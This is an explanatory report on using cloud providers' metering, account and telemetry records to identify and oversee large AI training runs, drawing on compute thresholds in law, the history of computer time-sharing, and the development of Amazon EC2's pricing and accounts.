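# Metered cloud computing as a chokepoint for AI oversight

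## What a cloud account records and why it matters for AI oversight

Cloud computing is the renting of computers over a network. A customer opens an account with a company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, runs machines in that company's data centres, and pays for what it uses. Most of the work on these machines has nothing to do with AI, but several of the companies that build the largest AI systems rent their machines in the same way. Since about 2023, researchers and governments have proposed using providers' ordinary business records (who the customer is, which machines it rented and for how long) to find out who is building such systems and on what scale. The proposals are attractive because providers already keep these records for billing.

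### Training runs and why laws count them in FLOP

A model like the one behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers, and a training run is the computation that finds good values for them. Software feeds the model a piece of data, measures the error in its prediction, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this on thousands of chips at once for weeks or months. Compute means the computing power, or the amount of computation, used to train a model or run it afterwards. Running a finished model to serve users is called inference. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, leaked data suggests that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days.

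The number of chips and days is a poor measure of a training run's size, because chips differ in speed. According to the same article, Nvidia's later H100 is about three times as fast as the A100, so the GPT-4 run would have taken roughly a month on the same number of H100s. The amount of arithmetic in a run is the same whichever chips are used. It is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single operation, such as a multiplication, on decimal numbers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 x 10^25 FLOP, based on the hardware and the duration of the run, both of which appear on a cloud bill.

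Regulators adopted total FLOP as a measure because it correlates with a model's ability. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) attributes this to "scaling laws": in many areas of AI, a model's score on its training task rises predictably with the compute used to train it. Compute is less closely related to danger. The paper's counterexample is AlphaFold 2, which beat humans at predicting the shapes of proteins and took fewer than 10^23 operations to train. A compute threshold, meaning a number of FLOP above which a law places duties on a developer or provider, will therefore cover large general models and miss small specialised ones.

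California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in September 2025, defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). If all eight billion people on Earth did one calculation a second, they would need about 400 million years to reach that number. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. The law applies to a developer as soon as it starts a run that it intends to take above the threshold.

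The threshold in the European Union's AI Act is ten times lower. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP of cumulative compute is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and so to pose systemic risk, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the European Commission's online copy of the law as it stood on 27 July 2026. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, combines a threshold of 10^26 FLOP with tests of how advanced the technology is and how widely it could affect fundamental rights, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. In the United States, regulation is left to the states. New York and Illinois have followed California, but Congress had passed no comprehensive framework as of September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory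 Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026).

Few models were close to these thresholds when legislators first set them. By Epoch AI's estimates, xAI's Grok-3 was the first model above 10^26, in February 2025, and the trend points to about 30 such models by the start of 2027. These are estimates because many developers no longer publish the figures. Without them, Epoch AI often infers the value from a model's test scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2. It puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 between 5 x 10^25 and 2 x 10^26, so the model could be above or below California's threshold.

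So an outsider often cannot tell whether the law applies, and SB 53 relies largely on the developer to work that out. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, describes the approach as trusting companies to manage and disclose their risks while government bodies check their claims. The California legislature recognized the difficulty with its threshold and told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, aiming for ones that parties other than the developer can verify. Cloud providers are obvious candidates to do this, although SB 53 does not require them to check anything.

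### Renting, meters and accounts

Renting servers creates records of the customer and their usage that owning servers need not. Similarly, someone who rents a car signs a contract, shows a licence and returns the car with a reading on the odometer, while an owner can drive for years without telling anybody. Renting servers, storage and networks is called infrastructure as a service, or IaaS. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), the US government's standard definition, specifies that an IaaS customer can run any software it likes, while the provider manages only the underlying machinery.

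Metering means measuring that use so that the provider can bill for it. Mell and Grance treat it as one of the five essential characteristics of cloud computing. The cloud account holds the customer's name, address and payment method, and the customer logs in through it to reach the machines.

Cloud providers measure more than they bill for. They collect usage telemetry, which consists of automatic readings, such as chip load, memory traffic and power draw, that show how hard the rented machines are working. Workload classification uses this telemetry to work out what kind of job a machine is running without reading the customer's data, much as someone could guess from a household's smart meter readings when the family cooks dinner.

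*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) describes what information cloud providers hold about their customers and how far a customer could falsify it. It draws on providers' privacy policies and conversations with large and small firms, so it reflects industry practice in early 2024.

| What the provider holds | Examples | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, card, internet addresses | Much of it, yes |
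| Billing measurements | Type of machine, hours of use | Very hard or impossible |
| Telemetry for a group of linked machines | Power draw, network traffic between machines | Only by changing the job, probably at a cost in speed |
| Telemetry for a single machine (some providers only) | Chip load, memory traffic | Only by changing the job, probably at a cost in speed |
| The job itself | Code, data, training settings | Providers do not normally see it |

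The provider's records are thus most reliable about machines and least reliable about people. Banks have had the same problem for much longer, and policy writers propose borrowing their remedy, know-your-customer (KYC) checks. These checks, such as showing a passport to open a bank account, establish who a customer is and who stands behind it. If the customer is a company, the check should identify its beneficial owner, the person or firm that ultimately owns or controls it. Egan and Heim (2023) pointed out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that US cloud companies had no obligation at the time to verify a customer's identity before giving it access to advanced AI chips.

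Some users have no account with the cloud provider. They go through a reseller, which buys cloud services and sells them on to its own customers, so the provider may have only the reseller's name on record.

### The chokepoint argument

The case for using these records starts from the hardware that very large training runs need: a great many advanced chips, close together and joined by fast links. An Epoch AI researcher estimated in an interview with Transformer that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips. Very few companies can design or make such chips. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield argue that this makes compute easier to govern than data or algorithms, because a regulator can count chips and withhold them, and nobody can assemble tens of thousands of them without being noticed.

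Large AI data centres cost so much to build that many AI developers instead rent computing power from a short list of firms. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) found that cloud partners own "virtually all" of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. OpenAI's main suppliers in 2026 were Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic relied mostly on Amazon and Google, and added SpaceX and CoreWeave that year.

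The third step is that a firm that rents out machines has to know whom to charge and how much in order to get paid. If all three steps hold, a handful of companies have a record of who used how much compute, and that record does not depend on what AI developers choose to disclose. A government could compare the record with a developer's disclosures. Heim, Fist and colleagues give the example of a developer who declares that it trained several small models and no large one. The provider checks whether the pattern of use fits the declaration and flags the case if it does not. They point to airlines and banks as precedents, since both have long checked identities and kept records on a government's behalf.

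Renting also lets the provider cut a customer off at any moment. Egan and Heim contrast this with selling chips abroad, where the seller loses all control once the chips have left. The cloud therefore matters to export control as well as to AI safety. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Those rules rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of each operation. An H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. A foreign company that cannot buy such a chip may still be able to use one over a network, without taking possession of it. Egan and Heim wrote in 2023 that no US rule then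 restricted this remote access.

### Where the argument can fail

The customer's identity is the least reliable part of the record. To be paid, a provider needs only a working card or a cleared transfer, and a customer can supply either while lying about everything else. This matters less for the biggest customers, since a firm that takes a hundred thousand chips on a multi-year contract can hardly be a stranger to its supplier. It matters more for smaller customers, where a front company, a stolen card or a reseller can hide the real user from the provider. False identities also make structuring easier, another term from banking. A depositor splits a large sum of cash into deposits that each fall below the amount the bank must report. A cloud customer would similarly split one large job across accounts or providers to keep each part below a threshold. No single provider would then see the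 total, so Heim, Fist and colleagues want all providers to report in one standard form.

Even when a customer gives its real name, the records may not show what it used the chips for. The bill for a month on 10,000 chips would be the same for one large training run, fifty small ones, or a chatbot answering the public. The bill does put an upper limit on the computation, so a customer who rented too few chip-hours for 10^26 FLOP did not reach 10^26 FLOP with that provider. A customer who rented enough may have used them for something else. Telemetry can narrow the possibilities, for instance because inference needs constant internet traffic and training mostly does not, but a customer with something to hide can disguise the job. Looking at the code and data would settle the question, but providers promise not to, and Heim, Anderljung and Belfield warn that wider access to such information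 would bring leaks and invite abuse by governments.

The last and plainest gap is that some developers do not rent their compute. Google and Meta own enormous numbers of chips and allot some to their own AI laboratories. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts Google DeepMind's use in December 2025 at the equivalent of about 1.6 million H100s, close behind OpenAI's 1.7 million. One of the world's two largest users of AI compute therefore does not rent most of it from an outside provider. Heim, Fist and colleagues would apply the same duties to companies that supply themselves. That may be sensible as law, but the logic of the chokepoint no longer applies, because the company keeping the records is also the one under inspection.

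Ten cases, from the sale of computer time before the cloud to a US rule of November 2026, test these points. They cover what providers needed to know about their customers to get paid, what more they came to record, and whether anyone can work out the size of a training run from a bill or recognise one from its telemetry. They also cover what providers and governments managed to do when they tried to act on such records, and how customers tried to stay hidden.

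## Time-sharing and the Sun Grid: selling computer time before the cloud

Logins, passwords and usage records predate the business of selling computing over a network. Universities needed them first, because many people wanted to use one very expensive computer. In the early 1960s the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) could use its large IBM computer for one eight-hour shift a day. About forty other New England colleges shared the second shift, and IBM kept the third. Users handed in their programs on punched cards, and the machine ran them one at a time. Getting a program to work usually took several attempts, with a wait for each.

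Time-sharing lets many people use one computer at once. The computer runs one person's program for a moment, then switches to the next, so quickly that everybody at a terminal (then a kind of electric typewriter) seems to have the machine to themselves. Fernando Corbató and two colleagues demonstrated MIT's Compatible Time-Sharing System, or CTSS, in November 1961 with four terminals. *The Compatible Time Sharing System (1961–1973)* (Walden and Van Vleck, 2011), a volume of recollections by people who built and used it, dates the start of service for MIT users to the summer of 1963. The system could eventually handle about thirty people at a time, some of whom dialled in from New Jersey.

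### Why the meter needed a password

When the machine ran one job at a time, keeping accounts took little more than a clock and the number on the user's cards. With thirty programs taking turns, only the computer could track the time each one used, and it had to identify each program's user. CTSS therefore gave each user an account, a password and private files, and counted the processor time each account used against a fixed allotment. Richard Mills issued the accounts and passwords and wrote the accounting software for Project MAC, the MIT laboratory that ran a second copy of CTSS. The passwords protected the allotments as well as the files, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Earliest Documented Case of Data Theft Was in 1962*. Without them, anyone who ran out of time could have used a colleague's allotment by typing that person's name.

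The account soon became a means of control too. The login program reserved places for particular groups, such as the School of Science. When the system slowed down, another program picked a user without a reserved place, gave three minutes' warning and logged that person out. Van Vleck recalled that people hated this. A printer in the machine room printed the identity of everyone who logged in.

When MIT retired CTSS in 1973, the organisers of a farewell ceremony drew up the guest list partly from the system's billing records, according to Multicians (2003), a website for veterans of CTSS's successor, Multics.

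### Allan Scherr's four hours

Allan Scherr, a doctoral student studying the performance of CTSS, needed many hours of processor time for his simulations but was allotted about four a semester. While adding measuring code to the operating system for his research, he noticed that it loaded each account's running total of time used into memory whenever that user's program ran. He added an instruction that reset his own total to zero, and used it whenever he neared four hours.

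This worked until the staff needed the space, removed his code and withdrew his permission to change the system. CTSS kept everyone's password in a single file, and it would print a file for anyone who submitted a card with the right account number and file name. Scherr submitted the card late one Friday night, collected the printout from a filing cabinet early on Saturday morning, and went back to resetting his total.

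To spread the risk, Scherr gave a copy of the passwords to J. C. R. Licklider, the official at the Defense Department's research agency who funded Project MAC, after getting a promise of immunity. Licklider used them to leave taunting messages in the laboratory director's account. Scherr also told two other researchers how to get more computer time. Robert Daley, who had helped to build CTSS, nearly caught one of them when he noticed a login by someone he knew was not there. Scherr later heard that the director had reprimanded one of the two. Scherr did not confess until a twenty-fifth anniversary party, where the former director assured him that he could keep his PhD.

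A date of 1964 or 1965 for the theft fits the rest of the story better than the spring of 1962, the date Scherr gave and Gizmodo and others have repeated. The 1962 date can hardly be right, because CTSS opened to MIT users in 1963, the year Project MAC began, and Peter Denning, one of the two researchers Scherr told about the theft, arrived at MIT in 1964.

Scherr could reset the meter only because his own code ran inside the system that did the counting, which is access a cloud customer doesn't have. Stolen passwords are a more lasting problem, because a thief who logs in as someone else leaves an accurate record of usage under the wrong name. Daley noticed the intruder only because he knew the real account holder was not there, and no employee of a company with millions of customers could know that about each of them.

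CTSS passwords leaked again in 1966, this time by accident, when an administrator swapped the password file with the message of the day. Everyone who logged in then saw every user's password. One user noticed and deliberately crashed the machine. The incident led to the idea of storing passwords only in a scrambled form that nobody can reverse.

### Computing as a utility

The builders of CTSS expected the same service to spread beyond the university. Mills remembered their aim as "computer power available at a wall socket". Planning for Multics, the successor to CTSS, began in 1964, and *Multics*, by Corbató, Saltzer and Clingen, describes the system as the prototype of a "computer utility". In 1966 Manley Irwin of the Federal Communications Commission predicted that data centres would sell computing power to the public within a decade, much as power companies distribute electricity. According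 to the website History of Computer Communications, *Business Week* forecast that the time-sharing market would grow from $20 million in 1968 to $2.5 billion within five years.

Comparing computer time to electricity assumes that the seller does not need to know how customers use it. A power company needs a meter, an address and a way to collect payment, and it does not ask what the customer plugs in.

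Commercial bureaus opened in many countries to sell time on shared computers, and several of those in the eastern United States employed people from the MIT circle. Customers dialled in from terminals in their own offices. A bill typically had separate charges for the hours a terminal stayed connected, the processor time its programs used and the files the customer kept on disk. Only the charge for processor time reflected how much computation a customer used. Someone who sat thinking at a terminal for an hour used almost no processor time but still occupied a telephone line and one of the machine's few user slots.

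Prices can also ration computer time, but too few directors of university computing centres realised that they were operating in a marketplace, according to *Microeconomics and the Market for Computer Services* (1973). Sutherland's *A futures market in computer time* (1968) had already described a way to ration by price without charging money. Users bid against each other for time on a shared computer, so the price of a slot rose and fell with demand. An administrator could favour important projects by giving them more to bid with. According to CommerceNet, later writers trace the idea of allocating computing through markets to this auction. Such an auction needs reliable identities as much as a fixed allotment does, since a user with two names would have two budgets.

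### Sun's dollar an hour

Personal computers eventually took over most of the work of time-sharing, but the idea of selling computing as a utility survived. Early in 2005 Sun Microsystems, a server maker, announced the Sun Grid, which would sell processor time over the internet at $1 per processor per hour. Sun planned centres in the United States, Canada, England and Scotland, which Aisling MacRunnels, the executive in charge, described as "one global grid" in eWeek's *Sun Opening a Global Grid*.

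Before the Sun Grid had a public website, Sun sold its capacity to large companies under individual contracts. The biggest of these early deals, in November 2005, was for more than a million processor-hours. The buyer, Virtual Compute Corporation, a seller of computing services, resold the capacity to a client that made imaging systems for oil and gas exploration, according to eWeek's *Sun Scores First Big Grid Computing Deal* (2005).

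The public version opened about a year late. At first Sun was short of machines because it had diverted them to large customers, according to IT World Canada. Testing then found security flaws. Sun also faced restrictions from the State Department, according to McMillan's *Security to blame for Sun Grid stumble*. Jonathan Schwartz, Sun's president, told McMillan that the US government classed Sun's servers as munitions. He said that when Sun proposed to offer them to users around the world, officials replied that they would "like to know all the people who use this".

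When Sun opened its grid to the public on 22 March 2006, it asked customers for more information than a utility needs. According to Galli (2006), *DoS Attack Brings Down Sun Grid Demo*, customers had to give a name, a home address, a PayPal account or another approved means of payment, and a description of what they meant to do with the grid. They also had to accept export terms. Sun then took up to 24 hours to check that they were not in a prohibited country or on a US list of restricted persons. According to Computerwoche's *Sun retail grid set to open for business*, the government required the check against the lists because someone could use a grid's computing power for malicious purposes. At first Sun accepted only customers in the United States, though the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) later advised that export rules did not require such a provider to ask a customer's nationality.

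Checking names against a list catches a restricted person who signs up under their own name, but not one who uses someone else's.

The service came under attack on its first day. Sun had offered a free text-to-speech demonstration that anyone could try without registering. Attackers flooded it with traffic until it went down. Sun restored it, the attackers brought it down again, and Sun moved it behind the login. The paid part of the grid kept running normally. Registration had kept the attackers out but also made customers wait, and Schwartz wanted signing up to become "as simple as applying for an eBay account", according to BetaNews' *Sun Close to Launching Public Grid* (2006).

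### Thirteen customers

In May 2007 Sun extended the service to 23 more countries, and Sun Microsystems' *Sun Expands Solaris 10 Powered Network.com Service to 24 Countries* (2007) lists China among them. A customer in China could now rent processors from an American company at the same rate as one in Texas. Sun still had only 13 customers when it stopped accepting new ones in late 2008, according to insideHPC's *Network.com closes to new users* (2008). At about the same time, a Sun executive said that "a lot of customers" still used the service, as CRN's *Sun Discusses Cloud Computing Tech, But Not Plans* reported. Sun may have been counting people who reached the grid through other firms.

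The business was small. By February 2008 the grid had about 1,000 processors, and customers kept 60 to 80 percent of them busy, according to HPCwire (2008). At a dollar per processor-hour, that use would have brought in $5 million to $7 million a year, less the time Sun gave away.

Big companies did not want to put their work on someone else's machines. Scott McNealy, Sun's chief executive, told McMillan that Sun had walked away from a bank that wanted it to guarantee that the bank's data would never be lost, and to take the blame if anybody got hold of it, even though Sun could not see the data. In *Sun to Open Public Portion of Grid* (Burt, 2006), the analyst Charles King said the obstacle was more cultural than technical, since most businesses felt more comfortable keeping control. Schwartz hoped to attract small customers instead. In an essay for MIT Technology Review (2006), he described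 a biologist friend who would bring his whole computing budget, about $10,000 a quarter, to a public grid. Later in 2006, Amazon gave small customers an alternative when it began renting out machines for a fraction of Sun's price.

Sun had also misjudged what people wanted to buy. It had planned for customers to run their own programs on the grid, but by 2008 as many as three quarters of the hours went to ready-made applications from its catalogue.

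### What the account could not yet do

Sun Grid customers in 2006 registered on a website, accepted terms before starting, and paid online per unit of use, much as cloud customers do today. According to Computerworld New Zealand, Sun charged only for the time a processor spent working on the customer's data. Converting those hours into FLOP would also require knowing the speed of the chips.

Sun had automated far less than today's providers have. Customers had to submit each job by hand through the website, and an interface that let their own software submit jobs was only in a limited trial when the service went abroad, according to iTnews' *Sun takes Grid international*. Sun's software distributed the jobs across servers that ran Sun's own operating system, whereas infrastructure as a service gives customers machines to run as they please.

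The check on identity weakened as Sun looked for more business. In February 2008 it started a programme for software companies that wanted to sell their products by the hour. Each company dealt with its own customers and ran their jobs on Sun's grid. A digital token attached to every job counted the processor time, and Sun told companies to buy more hours when they ran low. These customers did not sign up with Sun or know that they were using its machines. Sun could therefore account for every hour but not identify the users, although US officials had asked two years earlier to know everyone who used the grid.

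## Amazon EC2: how the modern cloud account and its prices developed

Amazon opened its Elastic Compute Cloud, or EC2, to a limited group of testers in August 2006, five months after Sun let the public onto its grid. Customers rented a server, loaded any software they liked and paid ten cents an hour, a tenth of what Sun charged for a processor. The server was virtual, meaning that software divided one physical machine into several that each behaved like a separate computer. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the subsidiary that runs EC2, calls each virtual server an instance. Signing up takes an email address, a billing address and a payment card, and AWS (2006) promised new servers within minutes.

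Before EC2, a business had to buy enough servers for its busiest day and leave them idle for much of the year. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Beta*, the blog post that introduced the service, quotes a researcher who needed 15 to 20 machines to process brain scans, only for a couple of hours every few weeks. On EC2, each run cost about four dollars.

Sun had charged only for the time a processor spent working. Amazon charged for as long as the server was switched on and counted any part of an hour as a full hour, according to Datamation's *Amazon Opens Up Cloud Computing Beta*. A server that sat idle all night therefore cost as much as one that ran at full capacity, so a cloud bill gives only an upper limit on computation.

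### Prices for steady and patient customers

Hourly pricing suited customers who needed servers intermittently, but by 2009 many customers were running the same servers around the clock, and they told Amazon they would make a commitment in return for a discount. Amazon (2009) responded with Reserved Instances, for which customers paid a one-off fee covering one or three years and then a much lower hourly rate. One early customer, the link-sharing service ShareThis, reported saving 40 percent of its usage costs. Reservations made payment depend less directly on use, because customers now paid part of the price in advance.

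Amazon's own machines also sat idle when demand dipped, and in December 2009 it began to auction this spare capacity as Spot Instances. Customers bid the most they would pay per hour. AWS set a price for each type of server in each region, adjusted it with supply and demand, and charged that same price to everyone who had bid above it. When the price rose past a customer's bid, AWS shut down that customer's servers. *Expanding the Cloud* (2009), a post on All Things Distributed, the blog of Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, recommended the service for work without a deadline, such as converting a film studio's archive, and advised customers to save their progress regularly. Vogels knew of no equivalent in the industry, although Sutherland had described an auction for computer time four decades earlier.

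AI training software also saves its progress and can resume after an interruption. A developer willing to wait could therefore train a model on spot machines, and the usage record would show many short rentals instead of one long one.

Some customers wanted hundreds of machines for ten minutes, but hourly billing charged them for the full hour. In October 2017 AWS began charging for most Linux servers by the second, with a one-minute minimum, so that customers could stop trying to fill every hour they paid for, according to AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 per second billing* (2017). Per-second billing makes measurements of a long training run only slightly more precise, because rounding a 90-day run up to the next hour adds less than 0.05 percent to its measured length.

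### One payer, many accounts

Companies soon had more than one account. A department might open its own, or engineers might keep the servers they were testing apart from those that customers used. Each account had its own bill and might not use enough by itself to earn a volume discount. In February 2010, AWS introduced consolidated billing, which let a company name one account to pay for all the others (AWS, 2010). The company received one combined bill, a cost report for each account, and discounts based on the total. From June 2012, the downloadable report listed both the payer and the linked account for each charge (AWS, 2012).

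In February 2017 AWS added a service called Organizations, which lets a company set rules for all its accounts from one place and create new ones automatically, as AWSInsider (2017) reported. One account, the management account, is responsible for all the others' charges.

This matters for structuring, the splitting of one large job to stay below a threshold. Large companies have ordinary reasons to spread their work over dozens of accounts, so a high number of accounts is not a sign of evasion, but a monitor who counts compute account by account will undercount. Counting by payer, as AWS already does to work out discounts, solves the problem within one organisation, but not when a customer uses two payers with no visible connection or two cloud companies. The payer may also not be the user. AWS now lets an outside account take over an organisation's invoices while the customer keeps control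 of its machines, which heise online's *AWS* describes as particularly relevant to resellers.

### Booking chips like hotel rooms

By 2023 demand for AI chips had outrun supply, and a customer who needed several hundred at once could not count on getting them. That year AWS began to sell Capacity Blocks, which AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML to reserve GPU capacity* compares to hotel rooms (GPU, for graphics processing unit, is the usual name for Nvidia's kind of AI chip). The customer chooses the number of servers and the dates, up to eight weeks ahead, and pays the full price upfront. AWS does not allow cancellations and shuts down anything still running when the booking ends. The longest booking was 14 days until November 2024, when AWS extended it to six months.

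A block gives a monitor more information than any other way to rent from EC2 without negotiating a contract. AWS places the servers in a block close together and joins them with fast links, as large training runs require, and it markets the product for machine learning. AWS can infer more about a customer's purpose from an order for 64 linked servers, each with eight H100s, than from 64 separate rentals. AWS also learns of the job weeks before it starts. But a customer can also use a block to run a finished model, and AWS records the booking, which the customer may not use in full.

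AWS cut its ordinary hourly prices for Nvidia servers by up to 45 percent in June 2025, according to its *Announcing up to 45% price reduction for Amazon EC2 NVIDIA GPU-accelerated instances* (2025), but it raised the price of Capacity Blocks twice in 2026. In January, the hourly rate for the p5e, a type of server with eight chips, went from $34.61 to $39.80 in most regions, as IT Pro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices* reported. In July, AWS raised prices across the service by about another 20 percent, according to Converge Digest's *AWS Raises EC2 Prices by About 20% for AI GPU Reservations* (2026). Two weeks on a p5e cost about $11,600 before the January increase and $13,400 after it for the same amount of computation, so the dollars on a bill are a poor guide to FLOP.

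### One server, from sign-up to invoice

If a customer rents one p5e instance, which contains eight Nvidia H200 chips, for 14 days at the ordinary hourly price, AWS makes at least six records in the process.

| Record | When AWS makes it | What it shows about a training run | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account number | At sign-up | Which customer to charge, and which access to cut off | Who is behind the account, and whether they have others |
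| Payer | At sign-up, or when the account joins an organisation | Which accounts belong together | The real user, if someone else pays |
| Usage limit | When the customer asks to run more or larger machines | The most the account can run at one time | What the customer wants the machines for |
| Region | When the server starts | Where the chips are | Where the customer is |
| Machine type | When the server starts | The number and speed of the chips | How hard they worked |
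| Start and stop times | When the server starts and stops | With the machine type, the most FLOP the customer could have used | Whether it was one training run, several, or none |

The last two rows are enough to calculate how much computing one server can do in 14 days. An H200, like an H100, can do up to 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so a server with eight H200s can do at most 1.9 x 10^22 operations in that time. Reaching 10^26, the figure in California's law, would take more than 5,000 such servers running for the same 14 days. In practice it would take many more, because chips seldom reach their top speed and much training uses 16-bit numbers, which they process about half as fast.

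The region determines which country has jurisdiction over the machine. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, counted the regions of six large cloud providers in October 2023. Of 187 regions, nine offered the H100, and eight of those were in the United States. Availability has since widened quickly. AWS's current user guide, *Capacity Blocks for ML*, lists H100 servers in Sweden, Britain, Japan, India, Australia, Indonesia and Brazil. None of the ten experts interviewed for *Compute North vs. Compute South*, three of them at large cloud providers, was willing or able to say how many chips are in each place. Without those numbers, an outsider cannot check whether the usage a provider reports accounts for all its machines.

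### Usage limits as a gate

EC2 has had usage limits since its 2006 test, when each account could run up to 20 servers, "or more by special arrangement". AWS still limits how much each account can rent by the hour in each region, and a customer who wants more has to ask. The limits protect customers from faulty programs that keep starting servers, and protect AWS from running out of machines or being left with unpaid bills.

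These limits also mean that a provider already makes a decision about large use before it happens. A government that wanted cloud companies to verify the identity of heavy users could require the check when a customer requests a higher limit. This would affect few people, because most customers never need large numbers of AI chips. It seems a better point for a know-your-customer check than sign-up, where the provider would have to examine millions of people who want to host a website.

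These limits leave gaps in oversight, however. The provider checks whether the customer will pay and whether it has machines to spare, and a rich customer with a bad purpose can pass both checks. The limits also apply to each account separately, so a customer who opens a second account gets a second allowance. Capacity Blocks do not count towards the ordinary limits. That makes commercial sense, since a customer who has paid in advance cannot leave an unpaid bill, but it exempts the bookings most suitable for AI training from the ordinary check.

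Capacity Blocks have their own limit, which is closer to what a monitor would want. An organisation can hold no more than 256 servers on any one date across all its accounts. With H100 servers, that is 2,048 chips, which would do about 6 x 10^25 operations in six months at full 8-bit speed. This is above the European Union's threshold and below California's. AWS also rents out newer Nvidia chips, which Epoch AI estimates are about two and a half times as fast. At full speed, 256 servers with these chips would exceed 10^26 operations in the same period. A fixed limit on the number of servers therefore allows more computation with each generation of chips.

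### Renting a model by the token

Many customers who want to use AI only need answers from a model that someone else has trained, and a chip server costs the same each hour whether it answers one question or thousands. Cloud companies therefore run the models themselves, share the machines among many customers, and charge by the token, a fragment of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. The bill depends on how many tokens the customer sends and receives. According to Anthropic, more than 100,000 customers use its Claude models through Amazon's version of this service, Bedrock. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its own platform would also become available inside AWS, with the "same account, same controls, same billing".

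Customers use Amazon Bedrock through the same account but pay by the token. The provider now chooses the chips, so the bill no longer lists the type of machine or the hours used. Converting tokens into FLOP would require knowing the model's size, which many developers keep secret. The missing information matters little for finding training runs, because nobody can build a large new model by sending questions to an old one through Bedrock. A monitor looking for training runs can therefore ignore most token bills.

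Whether it should is less clear. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that models increasingly gain ability after training, for instance by reasoning for longer or by producing many answers and keeping the best. On this view, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might match one trained with 10^26 by doing more work on each question. Ansari did not test this illustration, but none of the legal training thresholds in the survey puts any duty on inference. Identity checks are also harder for token customers. Customers who train large models are few and commit to long jobs, while token customers send many small requests, often from programs. A monitor would have to track what they ask to learn much, which would clearly reduce their privacy.

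Token sales also complicate developers' accounts. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic pays its cloud partners for the computing behind the Claude models they sell, while OpenAI, at least before 2026, did not pay Microsoft for the computing behind the OpenAI models Microsoft sold. The same kind of work could therefore appear under the developer's name at one provider and under the provider's name at another. Epoch AI estimates that the choice of method changes a developer's total by 10 to 25 percent.

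### Contracts measured in gigawatts

The largest developers negotiate contracts that last for years and reserve whole data centres, since neither hourly prices nor Capacity Blocks would serve a developer who wants several hundred thousand chips. These contracts usually measure capacity in electrical power. In April 2026 Anthropic, which was already using more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, committed more than $100 billion over ten years to AWS for up to five gigawatts of new capacity. In a smaller contract from August, it took 460 megawatts from the cloud company Nscale for six years at a reported $45 billion (Kobie 2026, in *Reports*). The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* puts the total for that period at $517 billion.

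These contracts give the developer chips that would otherwise go to a competitor, and give the provider a promise of income before it spends billions on a building. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana is an example. Epoch AI estimates that the campus held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 470,000 H100s, and treats Anthropic as its only or main user.

The upper limit on computation that a provider can infer from a bill is almost useless at this scale. The Indiana campus could perform 10^26 operations in about 30 hours at top 8-bit speed, or in five days at a quarter of that speed. The limit inferred from a month's bill there would be many times that number, whatever Anthropic had used the chips for. To know more, the provider would have to look at telemetry or ask Anthropic.

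Rules should therefore focus on who the customer is when a stranger pays by card, and on what the chips are doing when a company leases a data center campus.

### Who owns the chips and who rents them

Five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that, among the developers that train the leading models, the five with the most compute together had less than half of the world's supply. The rest went to uses such as smaller developers' models, image and video generation, and the systems that choose advertisements. Renting many AI chips is therefore weak evidence that a customer is training a leading model.

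Epoch AI's estimates for the five developers, in chips equivalent to an H100, show how differently they get their compute.

| Developer | Compute at the end of 2025 | Where it came from | Outside companies with usage records |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave | Several, each seeing only its own part |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | Its parent company, Google | None for most of it |
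| Anthropic | 1.2 million | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google | Several, each seeing only its own part |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | Its parent company, Meta, with some rented since late 2025 | Only for the rented part |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.6 million | Mostly its own data centres in Memphis | None for most of it |

OpenAI and Anthropic account for 2.9 million of the 6.1 million in the table. On these figures, which have wide margins of error, outside providers hold records for roughly half of the compute that the leading developers use. For the other half, only the developer or its parent company holds records.

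The boundary between owners and renters of compute has also begun to shift. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes xAI, before SpaceX bought it, as the only major company devoted purely to AI that owned most of its compute. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic an entire data centre in Memphis, with chips equal to about 300,000 H100s, and part of a second one, for up to $15 billion a year. Microsoft rents capacity from smaller cloud companies and rents it out again, so even a large provider may not own the machines it bills for.

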